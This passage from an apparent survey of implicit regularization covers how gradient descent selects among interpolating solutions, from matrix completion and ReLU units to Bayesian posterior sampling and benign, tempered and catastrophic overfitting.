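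The initial predictions are of size α²√k, so they can be tiny while α²k is not. With k = 10,000 and α = 0.03, the entries of the initial product are about 0.09, but α²k is 9. Width can therefore push a network into the kernel regime even when its initial outputs are small. Observations of individual matrix entries do not meet the commuting condition, but Woodworth and colleagues found the same pattern for them in their 2020 experiments.

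Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, prove that no norm can work in general. They find matrix completion problems in which gradient-based training drives every norm, and every quasi-norm, towards infinity. A two-by-two matrix shows how this can happen:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | a (not observed) | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 0 |

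The nuclear norm and the Euclidean norm are both smallest at a = 0. Suppose U and V both start at 0.1 times the identity matrix, so their product has a positive determinant. Under gradient flow, the determinant changes at a rate proportional to its own value, so it can shrink towards zero but never become negative. Every exact fit has determinant a·0 − 1·1 = −1, so training can never reach an exact fit.

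It can only come closer. When every observed entry is within 0.01 of its target, a positive determinant requires the missing entry a to exceed 0.99²/0.01, or about 98. Within 0.001, a must exceed 998. As the loss approaches zero, a grows without limit, and so does every norm of the matrix. The smaller singular value becomes negligible relative to the larger one, so the matrix gets closer to rank one in relative terms.

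The limit is infinite only because the observed corner is exactly 0, but the conflict with norms does not depend on that. If the corner is 0.01, a rank-one completion exists with a = 100. From the same start, gradient flow cannot converge to an exact fit with a below 100, even though a = 0 would fit equally well and have a far smaller norm.

Razin and Cohen suggest that training minimises rank instead, and report experiments where this also describes a certain class of nonlinear networks. Rank and nuclear norm favour the same completion in many problems, so earlier experiments could support either explanation. The two-by-two example separates them, but it depends on the starting point, and the argument above does not cover a product that starts with a negative determinant.

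### A single ReLU unit that minimises no function

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, prove that even for a single ReLU unit, max(0, w·x), the solution gradient flow reaches cannot be characterised as minimising some nontrivial function R(θ) among the interpolating solutions, even if R need not be a norm or a rank. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) states precisely that, for every nontrivial R, gradient flow can converge to a global minimum of the loss that does not minimise R among the global minima.

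Two small datasets show the difficulty. Dataset A contains only the input (1, 0) with output 3, so every w with w1 = 3 fits it. Starting from (1, 1), gradient flow moves straight to (3, 1).

Dataset B adds the input (−1, 2) with output 0. The unit fits this example whenever −w1 + 2·w2 ≤ 0, so (3, 1) fits dataset B too. But at the start, the unit outputs 1 on the new example, and gradient descent lowers w2 to reduce the error. As w1 grows, the unit's output on this example soon reaches 0, and the example stops affecting the weights. By then w2 has fallen to about 0.79, where it stays while w1 reaches 3.

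Both endpoints fit both datasets. If gradient flow minimises R, then R(3, 1) can be no larger than R(3, 0.79) given dataset A, and no smaller given dataset B, so the two values must be equal. Multiplying the added input by different positive constants can move the endpoint to any point between (3, 0.6) and (3, 1), so R must be constant on that segment. The added example changes which solution training finds, even though it does not affect which solutions fit at the end.

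In a linear model with squared loss, training ends at the interpolating solution nearest the initialization, whatever path it takes. A ReLU unit can end elsewhere because it can switch off on an example partway through training.

Vardi and Shamir show that a function of the parameters can still describe the choice approximately for a single unit, and their result leaves open descriptions that depend on the data or the training path. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove a similar impossibility result with one exception, called balancedness. Under gradient flow, the sum of a hidden unit's squared input weights minus its squared output weight stays constant. Units that start near zero therefore end with input and output weights of nearly equal norm, but this leaves most of the function undetermined.

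### Networks with skip connections and smooth units

Many practical networks are not homogeneous, because skip connections add terms that grow at different rates as the parameters grow, and the outputs of smooth alternatives to ReLU do not scale in exact proportion to their inputs. Cai and colleagues extend the KKT result to networks that are nearly homogeneous.

Exact homogeneity of order M means that ∇f·θ = M·f. Cai and colleagues let the two sides differ by an amount that grows at most like ‖θ‖^(M−1), and they assume similar bounds on f and its gradient. They then compare the network with its leading part, the limit of f(rθ)/r^M as r grows. For example, if a network with one input x has output u·x + v·u·x, where the first term comes from a skip connection, its order is 2 and its leading part is v·u·x.

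The loss must also fall further before the theorem applies than it must for a homogeneous network, which needs an average loss below 1/n. In this example, with x = ±1, the loss must fall below exp(−‖θ‖)/n, which is about 150 times smaller when the parameters have length 5. This threshold ensures that the leading part alone classifies every example correctly. From then on, under gradient flow on exponential loss, the margin increases almost steadily and the direction of the parameters converges. If the network is also continuously differentiable and its gradient approaches that of the leading part, the limit is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem for the leading part. The same holds for gradient descent with any fixed step size if the second derivatives are suitably bounded and the loss is small enough for that step size.

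These conditions cover fully connected networks with smooth units such as GELU. ResNets (a common family of image networks with skip connections) also qualify as nearly homogeneous if they omit batch normalization. Normalization layers and the softmax, which standard attention layers use to turn scores into weights, do not qualify because their outputs stay bounded. The theorem therefore does not apply to attention layers that contain a softmax, or to most large language models.

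The parameter norm also grows slowly. Cai and colleagues show that ‖θ‖ grows in proportion to (log t)^(1/M), where M is the network's order, which is 18 for an 18-layer ResNet. If the norm followed this rate exactly, extending training from a thousand steps to a trillion would increase it by only about 8 percent. The lower-order terms would keep nearly all their influence in any feasible run, so for deep networks the limiting margin problem may be of little use for describing the network that training returns.

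### Attention models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention, which combines the items in a context, weighting each by how well it matches a query. Standard attention computes these weights with a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Linear attention, a common simplification, omits the softmax.

Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, study a model that sees N labelled examples from a new task and then classifies a further input x. They fix some of its parameters so that the score becomes

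((1/N) · Σ yᵢxᵢ)ᵀ W x.

This is linear in the entries of W, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies directly, with each training task treated as one example. Gradient descent therefore converges to the maximum-margin direction for W.

In this setting, the selected solution also provably generalizes to new tasks. Each task consists of two Gaussian clusters with opposite centres at distance R from the origin, and the centres of all tasks lie in a shared k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space. After training on enough tasks, the maximum-margin W needs about k/R⁴ examples of a new task to classify it with small error, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner without the earlier tasks needs about d/R⁴, which is a hundred times as many when d = 1,000 and k = 10. Even a learner that knows the subspace could not do much better than k/R⁴. The guarantee requires R to be large enough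 and applies to the simplified model, which has no softmax.

In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) study the task of finding the earlier item in a sequence that matches the last one and outputting the item that followed the match. They keep the softmax but freeze the first of two attention layers, fix how the second layer copies an item, and train only the matrix W that computes the matching scores, using squared loss.

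With squared loss, the weights can normally settle at a finite solution. But a softmax gives the correct item a weight of exactly 1 only when its score exceeds all others by an infinite amount. Gonon and colleagues prove that when the dimension is large enough, random data of this kind usually cannot be fit exactly with finite weights. If training still drives the loss to zero, W must grow without bound, as it does with logistic loss. Its direction then converges to that of the matrix that separates correct from incorrect matches with the widest margin.

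The norm grows like half the logarithm of the number of steps, times the norm of the hard-margin solution. The factor is a half, instead of 1 as in the linear logistic case, because the squared loss falls as the square of the misplaced attention, so half the score margin gives the same loss.

The theorem assumes that during training the sum of the squared gradient norms stays finite, the coefficients that squared loss adds to the gradient stabilize, and interactions between errors become negligible. Gonon and colleagues checked these conditions on one representative successful run. In other configurations, the direction of W was about 18 to 37 degrees from the maximum-margin direction when training ended, and they could not tell whether it was still converging or had settled elsewhere.

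They also train W as a single matrix, whereas practical transformers use a product of trained key and query matrices. They leave open whether this factorisation would change the norm that defines the margin from Euclidean to nuclear.

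## Posterior weighting over the same solutions

In linear regression with a standard Gaussian prior and no noise, the posterior mean is the minimum-norm solution, so gradient descent from zero makes the same predictions as posterior weighting. In classification, the predictions can differ because the maximum-margin classifier is not always near the centre of the version space.

### The posterior mean is the minimum-norm solution

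A standard Gaussian prior gives each weight mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the others. Its density depends only on the length of w, so it has the same shape in every direction. Any weight vector is the sum of a combination of the training inputs and a perpendicular vector in the null space, and under this prior those two parts are independent. Noise-free outputs fix the first part at X⁺y, the minimum-norm solution. They carry no information about the null-space part, which keeps its prior distribution. A draw from the posterior is therefore

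w = X⁺y + Pz,

where z is a standard Gaussian vector and P projects it onto the null space. Since Pz averages to zero, the posterior mean is X⁺y.

For the single example with input (1, 2) and output 5, the posterior is the distribution of (1, 2) + s·(2, −1)/√5, where s is a standard Gaussian variable.

| New input | Gradient descent from zero | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
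| (2, 4) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | √5, or 2.24 |

If every weight had a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the posterior mean would stay the same, but the standard deviation at (2, −1) would be 22.4.

The posterior mean can be very unlike a typical posterior draw. In a model with a million weights and fifty thousand examples, the null-space part of a draw has a squared length of about 950,000. If the true weights come from the prior, the minimum-norm solution has a squared length of only about 50,000 and is about 22 percent as long as the true weights. The minimum-norm solution still has the lowest expected squared error, because the null-space part of the true weights is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions, so zero is the best guess for it.

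### A random start gives a posterior draw

Gradient descent from w0 ends at w0 + X⁺(y − Xw0), which equals X⁺y + Pw0. If w0 is drawn from the standard Gaussian prior, this endpoint is an exact sample from the posterior. Training replaces the part of w0 that the data determine and leaves the rest unchanged. Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented this result in *Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models* at the 2017 workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses a version for likelihoods that allow noise.

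The run that started at (3, 0) and ended at (3.4, 0.8) is one such draw. It is unlikely, because s = 2.7, and it predicts 6 at (2, −1), where the posterior mean is 0.

If the true weights come from the prior, a single random run predicts worse on average than a run from zero. At (2, −1), the run from zero predicts the posterior mean, whose expected squared error is the posterior variance, 5. A random run has an expected squared error of 10, because its own deviation from the posterior mean adds another 5. Averaging the predictions of k random runs reduces the expected squared error to 5 + 5/k, or 5.5 for ten runs. One run from zero therefore predicts as well as the average of infinitely many random runs, but the spread of the random runs also estimates the uncertainty.

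### The start must match the units

The exact match requires the distribution of starting weights to agree with the measure of distance that gradient descent uses. Suppose the prior gives the first weight a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 10. The posterior mean then minimises w1² + (w2/10)² among the solutions, which gives about (0.01, 2.49). Gradient descent from zero reaches the same solution if the second feature is measured in millimetres instead of centimetres. Choosing units for gradient descent has the same effect on the prediction as choosing a Gaussian prior.

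Drawing the start from this wider prior without changing the units does not give posterior draws. The runs end on the right line, but around the wrong point and with the wrong spread:

| | Centre | Mean output at (1, 0) | Standard deviation at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | (0.01, 2.49) | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Gradient descent from random starts | (1, 2) | 1 | 4.1 |

Under the prior, a large w2 is much more likely than a large w1, so the observed output is mostly evidence about w2. Gradient descent in the original units does not use the prior and changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 2 from any starting point.

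Unlike a selection rule, posterior weighting can use the data to compare such priors through the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed outputs averaged over the prior. For the output 5, it is 0.015 under the standard prior and 0.019 under the wider one, so this example favours the wider prior by a factor of about 1.3. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, connect the marginal likelihood to gradient descent. They train models from random starts on the first i − 1 examples and measure the loss on example i, for each i in turn. With a Gaussian likelihood, they prove that the negative sum of these losses is, on average and up to a constant, a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. A model that predicts new examples well after seeing only a few therefore gets a higher bound.

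### Wide networks need a correction

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel. It extends the Gaussian prior to function spaces, and its noise-free posterior mean is the interpolating function with the smallest kernel norm. For the kernel min(x, x′), the posterior mean joins the data points with straight lines. Halfway between two points that are 0.4 apart, the posterior standard deviation is 0.32. Individual draws are jagged curves with infinite kernel norm, so the difference in norm between the posterior mean and the draws is extreme in this case.

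One might expect a very wide network, trained from random weights, to return a draw from such a posterior. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain why it does not. With squared loss, an infinitely wide network ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is its initial function, Θ is the neural tangent kernel and X stands for all the training inputs. Over random starts, f₀ averages to zero, so the average network is the posterior mean for a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. But the initial functions have a different covariance, K, because only the last layer's weights contribute to it in the same way as they contribute to Θ. As with the mismatched units, the runs then have a spread that no posterior with either kernel would give.

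Training only the last layer removes the mismatch, because the kernel of the last layer alone is K, but the earlier layers then stay random and learn no features. He and colleagues instead train all the layers and add a fixed random function to each network. They build this function by drawing a second set of starting weights, setting its last layer to zero, and multiplying it by the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. The added function has covariance Θ − K, so the sum starts with covariance Θ, and training turns it into an exact posterior draw in the infinite-width limit. Because the added function is independent of f₀, it can only increase the variance of the predictions. Ordinary ensembles of very wide networks are therefore more confident than this posterior, although their average prediction is the same.

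Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, apply the random-start idea after ordinary training. They replace the trained network with a linear approximation and run gradient descent on it from random starts, which gives approximate draws from a Gaussian process posterior. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) notes that the condition for exactness, that the training examples have linearly independent gradient features, is reasonable when all the parameters of a large network vary but often fails for the last layer alone.

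### Drawing, voting and averaging

Linear classifiers trained with logistic loss approach the same maximum-margin direction from every random start, so the runs do not produce posterior draws. The noise-free posterior keeps every classifier in the version space.

A learner can use that posterior in several ways. The Gibbs classifier draws one classifier at random from the posterior and returns its label. The posterior vote returns the label chosen by the posterior-weighted majority of classifiers. The Bayes point is a single classifier meant to approximate the vote. For a linear model, it is usually the posterior mean of the weights, so its score at any input is the posterior average of the classifiers' scores.

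Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 3), both labeled +1, and the prior is uniform over directions. A classifier is correct on both if w1 and w2 are positive, so the version space is the quarter circle from 0° to 90°, centred at 45°. The maximum-margin problem requires w1 ≥ 1 and 3·w2 ≥ 1, so its solution is (1, 1/3), at an angle of 18.4°.

The maximum-margin classifier gives the new input (0.5, −0.87) a positive score, 0.5 − 0.29 = 0.21, and labels it +1. Only directions below 30° give this input a positive score, and they make up a third of the posterior, so the posterior vote labels it −1. The Bayes point also labels it −1.

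If the true direction is equally likely to be anywhere in the version space and test inputs come from all directions equally often, the expected errors are:

| Classifier | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Posterior vote, or Bayes point at 45° | 12.5% |
| Gibbs classifier | 16.7% |
| Maximum margin at 18.4° | 16.9% |

The maximum-margin classifier does slightly worse here than a random choice among the classifiers that fit the data, because of the length of the second input. Shortening that input from (0, 3) to (0, 1) leaves the version space, and therefore the posterior, unchanged, but moves the maximum-margin direction to 45°.

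Posterior weighting does not depend on the lengths of individual inputs, but it does depend on the units of the features. In this example, recording the second feature in units ten times smaller leaves the maximum-margin classifier at (1, 1/3) in the original units. But a uniform prior over directions in the new units puts the Bayes point at (1, 10), and less than 4 percent of the posterior now labels (0.5, −0.87) as +1.

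Scaling every training input to length 1 makes the maximum-margin direction match the version space's centre of mass in two dimensions, but not in general. With this scaling, the margin of a direction is the sine of its angular distance from the nearest edge of the version space, so the maximum-margin direction is the centre of the largest circle that fits inside. Suppose that with three weights the version space is a thin triangle on the sphere of directions, with a base of 1° and a height of 10°. The centre of the largest circle is only about 0.5° above the base, while the centre of mass is 3.3° above it. If a test input's boundary crosses the triangle 1.5° above the base, the maximum-margin classifier gives that input the opposite label from about 72 percent of the posterior.

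### What the Bayes point guarantees

The posterior vote errs on an input only if at least half the posterior errs there. Its error is therefore at most twice the Gibbs error, whatever the prior and the true labels. Bernstein, Farhang and Yue (2021), in *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine*, prove a similar bound for the posterior mean:

error of the Bayes point ≤ e · Gibbs error, where e ≈ 2.72.

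The bound requires the score to be linear in the weights, though the features can be any function of the input. It also requires the posterior to have a log-concave density on a convex set of positive volume. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, as with a Gaussian. Restricting a Gaussian to a version space keeps this property, because each training example restricts the weights to one side of a plane.

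The proof uses a result from convex geometry. When a plane cuts such a distribution in two, the side that contains the centre of mass holds at least 1/e of the probability, about 37 percent. So if the Bayes point mislabels an input, at least 37 percent of the posterior mislabels it too. The centre of mass can lie on the smaller side of a cut. In the thin triangle, a cut parallel to the base and just below the centre of mass leaves only 4/9 of the area on the centre's side. For a cone, this share falls towards 1/e as the dimension grows.

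No bound of this form holds for the maximum-margin classifier, whatever constant replaces e. If the second training input is (0, 100) instead of (0, 3), the maximum-margin direction is at 0.6°. Some test inputs have a boundary at 1°, and the maximum-margin classifier gives them the opposite label to about 99 percent of the posterior. If the majority label is correct, the Gibbs error on those inputs is about 1 percent and the maximum-margin error is 100 percent.

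A factor of e is a weak guarantee, since one hopes that averaging will beat a random draw. Bernstein and colleagues also use a known bound that can show such an improvement:

vote error ≤ 1 − (1 − 2·Gibbs error)² / agreement.

Here "agreement" is the squared difference between the shares of the posterior that predict each of the two labels, averaged over inputs. If the Gibbs error is 40 percent and about 61 percent of the posterior predicts the majority label at each input, the agreement is about 0.05 and the vote errs on at most 20 percent of inputs. The vote gains most when individual classifiers err often but on different inputs. The Bayes point's error exceeds the vote's by at most the share of inputs on which the two disagree.

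### Kernel interpolation as a Bayes point

The same work shows that a classifier trained by interpolation can be a Bayes point. Take a Gaussian process prior and keep only the functions with the correct sign at every training input. One can sample from this posterior by first drawing outputs Υ at the training inputs, conditional on their signs, and then drawing the function's value at a new input x:

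f(x) = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Υ + Gaussian noise with mean zero.

Averaging removes the noise and replaces Υ by its mean. The Bayes point is therefore the minimum-norm function that interpolates the average outputs, not the labels +1 and −1. Bernstein and colleagues consider these averages intractable for large datasets. They change the posterior so that the training outputs are independent and have equal variance before the restriction to the correct signs. The average outputs then all have the same magnitude, so interpolating the labels gives the same classifier as interpolating the averages.

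In the example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 3), the outputs are w1 and 3·w2. Under a standard Gaussian prior, given that both outputs are positive, they average 0.80 and 2.39. Interpolating these averages gives the weights (0.80, 0.80), which lie at 45°, the centre of the version space. Interpolating the labels gives (1, 1/3), which is also the maximum-margin solution because both examples are support vectors. This solution is the Bayes point of the changed posterior, in which w2 is typically a third the size of w1. The changed posterior puts about two thirds of its probability on weights that classify (0.5, −0.87) as +1, compared with one third for the original posterior.

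The result concerns interpolation, which coincides with the maximum-margin solution only when every example is a support vector, and for plain labels it concerns a posterior whose variances depend on the training inputs. It is therefore not a claim that the maximum-margin classifier is a Bayes point. Bernstein and colleagues also use "large margin" in a different sense. They fit a wide network to the labels multiplied by γ and let γ grow relative to the scale of the random function that the prior produces. For the single training input (1, 2) with label +1 and a standard Gaussian prior, the posterior score at (3, −2) has mean −0.2γ and standard deviation 3.6. With γ = 1, only 52 percent of the draws label this input −1, but with γ = 100 practically all do. A large γ makes practically every draw classify like the interpolating function, but it does not increase the distance from the decision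 boundary to the closest example relative to other classifiers.

Combining the factor e with an older bound on the Gibbs error, Bernstein and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over n training examples, the Bayes point's error is at most

e · [1 − exp(−(log(1/p) + log(2n/δ))/(n − 1))],

where p is the prior probability of labelling all the training examples correctly. For large n, this guarantees better than coin-flipping only if log(1/p) is below about 0.20·n. A prior that treats all labellings as equally likely has log(1/p) = 0.69·n, so the prior must already favour the observed labels strongly. For plain label interpolation, a larger quantity takes the place of log(1/p).

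In a 2021 experiment on separating even from odd MNIST digits, the bound was too loose to guarantee anything. But the label-interpolating function had almost exactly the same error as a vote of 100,000 draws, and both did much better than single draws. The group reports a similar match for finite networks. Because the draws came from the changed posterior, the experiment supports replacing the vote with an average but does not test how much changing the posterior reduces accuracy.

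### Error rates when the prior is right

For linear classifiers with random inputs, physicists worked out how much error each way of choosing leaves. Opper and Kinzel (1996), in *Statistical Mechanics of Generalization*, review several such problems for the perceptron, their name for a linear classifier. A true direction, drawn uniformly, labels random inputs without noise, and the learner has the correct prior. When the number of weights d and the number of examples n are both large, the error depends only on the ratio α = n/d. For large α it is a constant divided by α:

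| Classifier | Error for large α | Error at 100 examples per weight | Extra examples needed to match the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior vote | 0.442/α | 0.44% | none |
| Maximum margin | 0.5005/α | 0.50% | 13% |
| Gibbs classifier | 0.625/α | 0.63% | 41% |

The Gibbs error is √2 times the vote's, for a geometric reason. When the prior is right, the true direction has the same distribution as one more posterior draw. In high dimensions, the cosine between any two draws is nearly the same value, q, so the cosine between a Gibbs classifier and the truth is also q. The average of many unit-length draws has squared length q and inner product q with the truth, so its cosine with the truth is q/√q = √q. A classifier's error is its angle from the true direction divided by 180°. For q close to 1, changing the cosine from q to √q halves its distance from 1 and so divides the angle by √2. The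 vote agrees with the average direction because, at a new random input, the draws' scores spread symmetrically around their average.

These constants apply to problems with many more examples than weights. A rough calculation covers the opposite case, in which many solutions interpolate the data. With few examples in high dimensions, random inputs are nearly perpendicular and equally long. By symmetry, the centre of the version space and the maximum-margin direction are then both close to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. This direction has a cosine of about √(2α/π) with the true direction, while a Gibbs classifier, drawn at random from those that fit the data, has a cosine of about 2α/π. With one example per hundred weights, the errors are 47.5 percent and 49.8 percent, so the maximum-margin solution's advantage over coin-flipping is about twelve times as large as the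 Gibbs classifier's.

The maximum-margin classifier is therefore a good substitute for the vote in this setting, but logistic regression with a well-chosen penalty on the squared length of the weights is a better one, with an error extremely close to the vote's. All these comparisons assume that the prior is right, the labels are clean and the inputs have no preferred direction. The example with (1, 0) and (0, 3) met the first two conditions, but its unequal input lengths removed the maximum margin's advantage over a random draw.

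### Gradient descent can select a whole distribution

Gradient descent can also train a distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) train a Gaussian distribution over weights w = μ + Sz, where z is standard Gaussian, by adjusting the mean μ and the matrix S to lower the expected loss. The usual variational method, which fits an approximate posterior, adds a penalty for moving away from the prior. Wenger and colleagues omit this penalty and start training at the prior.

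One might expect the spread to collapse to zero, since the loss contains nothing that rewards uncertainty. For a linear model with squared loss, the expected loss is

L(μ) + (1/2n) · Σ ‖Sᵀxᵢ‖².

The second term penalises spread only at the training inputs, so training removes the components of S's columns along those inputs. It leaves the null-space components unchanged, as it does for the weights of a single model. The mean moves to the interpolating solution nearest the prior mean.

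Wenger and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the Gaussian closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance, among all Gaussians of this form that minimize the expected loss. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The result also holds for stochastic gradient descent and momentum, provided training converges to a minimum. It extends the nearest-solution rule from points to distributions. The final distribution is the same as the one produced by many separate runs started from prior draws.

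With a standard Gaussian prior, the limit is the exact noise-free posterior, with a standard deviation of √5 at (2, −1) in the running example. With the prior that gives the second weight a standard deviation of 10, the limit has the same wrong centre and spread as the random runs. If S must be lower triangular, as in the common Cholesky factorisation, training from the standard prior gives a standard deviation of 2 at (2, −1) instead of √5, because some entries of S cannot change.

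For separable data with exponential loss, the mean grows like log t times the maximum-margin solution ŵ, while the spread shrinks to zero at the training inputs and keeps its prior size in the null space. Wenger and colleagues prove this for small enough steps and almost all datasets. They divide out the mean's log t growth, leave the spread unscaled, and then state that the limit is the closest to the prior.

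Without that rescaling, the mean eventually grows much larger than the spread. For the single training input (1, 2) with label +1 and a standard Gaussian prior, the mean score at (3, −2) is about −0.2·log t, while the standard deviation stays at 3.6. The share of the trained distribution that labels this input −1 is about 65 percent after a thousand steps and 94 percent after a trillion, and it approaches 100 percent. Under the noise-free posterior with a uniform prior over directions, the share is fixed at 54 percent. Gradient descent on a distribution can reproduce the posterior exactly in regression, but in classification the share that assigns the maximum-margin label approaches 100 percent, even at inputs where the posterior is almost evenly split.

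## Noisy labels: when the best predictor does not fit the training data

When labels are noisy, the true function misses some of them, so every solution that interpolates the training data has fit some noise. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) measures this noise in bits. In its running example, noise flips 20 percent of the labels for half of the inputs and 10 percent for the other half, so every interpolating solution must store 0.595 bits of noise per training example on average. How much this harms predictions at new inputs depends on where the solution stores the noise.

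### Many weak features can absorb noise cheaply

Suppose an output equals one strong feature of variance 1 plus noise of variance 1. The learner also sees many weak features that have no effect on the output and whose variances add up to 1. With 100 examples and independent Gaussian features, the minimum-norm solution has roughly the following excess error, meaning its expected squared error on new data minus that of the best in class:

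| Number of weak features | Excess error |
|---|---|
| 110 | 10 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |

Least squares on the strong feature alone would have an excess error of about 0.01. With 10,000 weak features, the model fits the noise exactly and still predicts almost as well.

This works because each training input has a nearly unique pattern of weak features. The minimum-norm solution fits a noise value by adding a multiple of that input's pattern to the weights. The inner product of a pattern with itself is about 1, and its inner product with a new input's pattern is about 0.01. A noise value of 1 therefore moves a new prediction by about 0.01. A hundred such shifts with random signs have a combined standard deviation of 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the expected squared error. With 200 weak features the patterns overlap much more, so fitting one example disturbs the fit to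 the others, and the weights must grow to compensate.

The total variance of the weak features must also be small. If their variances added up to 100 instead of 1, these features would fit signal as well as noise. The weight on the strong feature would shrink from 1 to about 0.5, giving an excess error of about 0.25.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turn this mechanism into a general condition. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the k strongest:

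r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If a few variances dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the expected excess error due to noise of variance σ² is, up to constant factors,

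σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The second is the error from using the remaining directions to fit the noise. In the example with 10,000 weak features, k* is 1 and R₁ is 10,000, so both terms are 0.01. If k* is not a small fraction of n, the excess error is at least a constant times σ².

Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n shrink to zero, with the largest variance scaled to 1. The condition on r₀ limits the total variance so the weak directions don't absorb the signal.

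These conditions are hard to meet when the input distribution stays fixed. If λ_k = 1/k², then r_k is about k, so k* is about bn and k*/n does not shrink as n grows. Among variances of the form k^(−α) · ln(k+1)^(−β), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of features grows faster than the number of examples. Even then, the theorem assumes that inputs have independent components after a linear transformation, and the gradient features of a wide neural network do not satisfy this assumption.

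A different selection rule can change the outcome. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to solutions that minimise other norms and shows that whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Many methods fall between harmless overfitting and complete failure. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by their error on new data as the number of examples grows:

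| Type | Error in the limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible | Kernel regression with a ridge penalty |
| Tempered | Above the lowest possible, but finite in regression and better than guessing in classification | One-nearest-neighbour, Laplace kernel without a penalty |
| Catastrophic | Infinite in regression, no better than guessing in classification | Gaussian kernel without a penalty |

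One-nearest-neighbour, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example, shows why tempered overfitting is common. If noise flips 10 percent of the training labels, the method copies a wrong label about 10 percent of the time, however many examples it has. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) notes that the method's error approaches at most twice the lowest possible error. Taking a vote among several neighbours, whose number grows slowly with the training set, removes the extra error but no longer fits every training label.

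Mallinar and colleagues derive the limiting error of kernel regression from the kernel's eigenvalues. If the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−α) with α > 1 and there is no ridge penalty, the expected squared error on new noisy outputs approaches ασ², compared with a minimum of σ². For the Laplace kernel, exp(−distance/w), in d dimensions, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess error is σ²/d. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i, and its error grows without bound.

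The derivation uses non-rigorous approximations from statistical physics, and it gives the wrong average noise variance for the Laplace kernel in one dimension with many data points. There, the kernel joins neighbouring points with almost straight lines. A prediction a fraction u of the way between two points has noise variance σ²((1 − u)² + u²), which averages (2/3)σ² instead of the predicted σ². Overfitting is tempered in both calculations.

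In experiments from 2022, Mallinar and colleagues trained image networks on labels with added noise. Networks trained until they fit every label were tempered, meaning that their error on clean test labels rose roughly one for one with the share of flipped training labels, and more data did not remove it. Networks whose training was stopped at the best time were close to benign. The datasets were moderate in size, and the group left open whether interpolating networks might overfit benignly on other tasks. A 2024 theorem, discussed below, establishes the same one-for-one relation for a special class of networks.

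### Logistic loss: the best stopping time comes before interpolation

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, ask what happens when logistic regression is the right model but the labels are noisy. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and an input x has the label +1 with probability

1/(1 + exp(−w*·x)),

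where w* holds the true weights. The variance of the true score w*·x stays bounded, so even w* mislabels a constant share of new examples. The inputs vary in at least n directions, so the training data are still separable, and gradient descent from zero eventually fits every wrong label.

Their simulation uses 1,000 examples with 2,000 features. Feature i has variance 1/i², the first 100 true weights are 1, and the rest are 0. The true score has a variance of about 1.63, so even w* mislabels about 29 percent of new examples. With suitable early stopping, gradient descent comes close to the lowest possible logistic loss and classification error on new data. If training continues, both rise as gradient descent approaches a perfect fit to the training data.

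The main theorem shows that this success is general. For any k, let w*_k keep the k components of w* that contribute most to the variance of the score, and let V_k be the variance due to the rest. Suppose gradient descent stops when its training loss falls to that of w*_k. With probability at least 1 − δ, its excess logistic loss on new data is then at most a constant times

√(max{1, tr(Σ)·‖w*_k‖²} · ln²(n/δ)/n) + V_k.

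Here tr(Σ) is the total variance of the features. A larger k leaves out less of w* but increases the first term. If k grows slowly enough with n, both terms go to zero for every problem of this kind, even if w* has infinite length.

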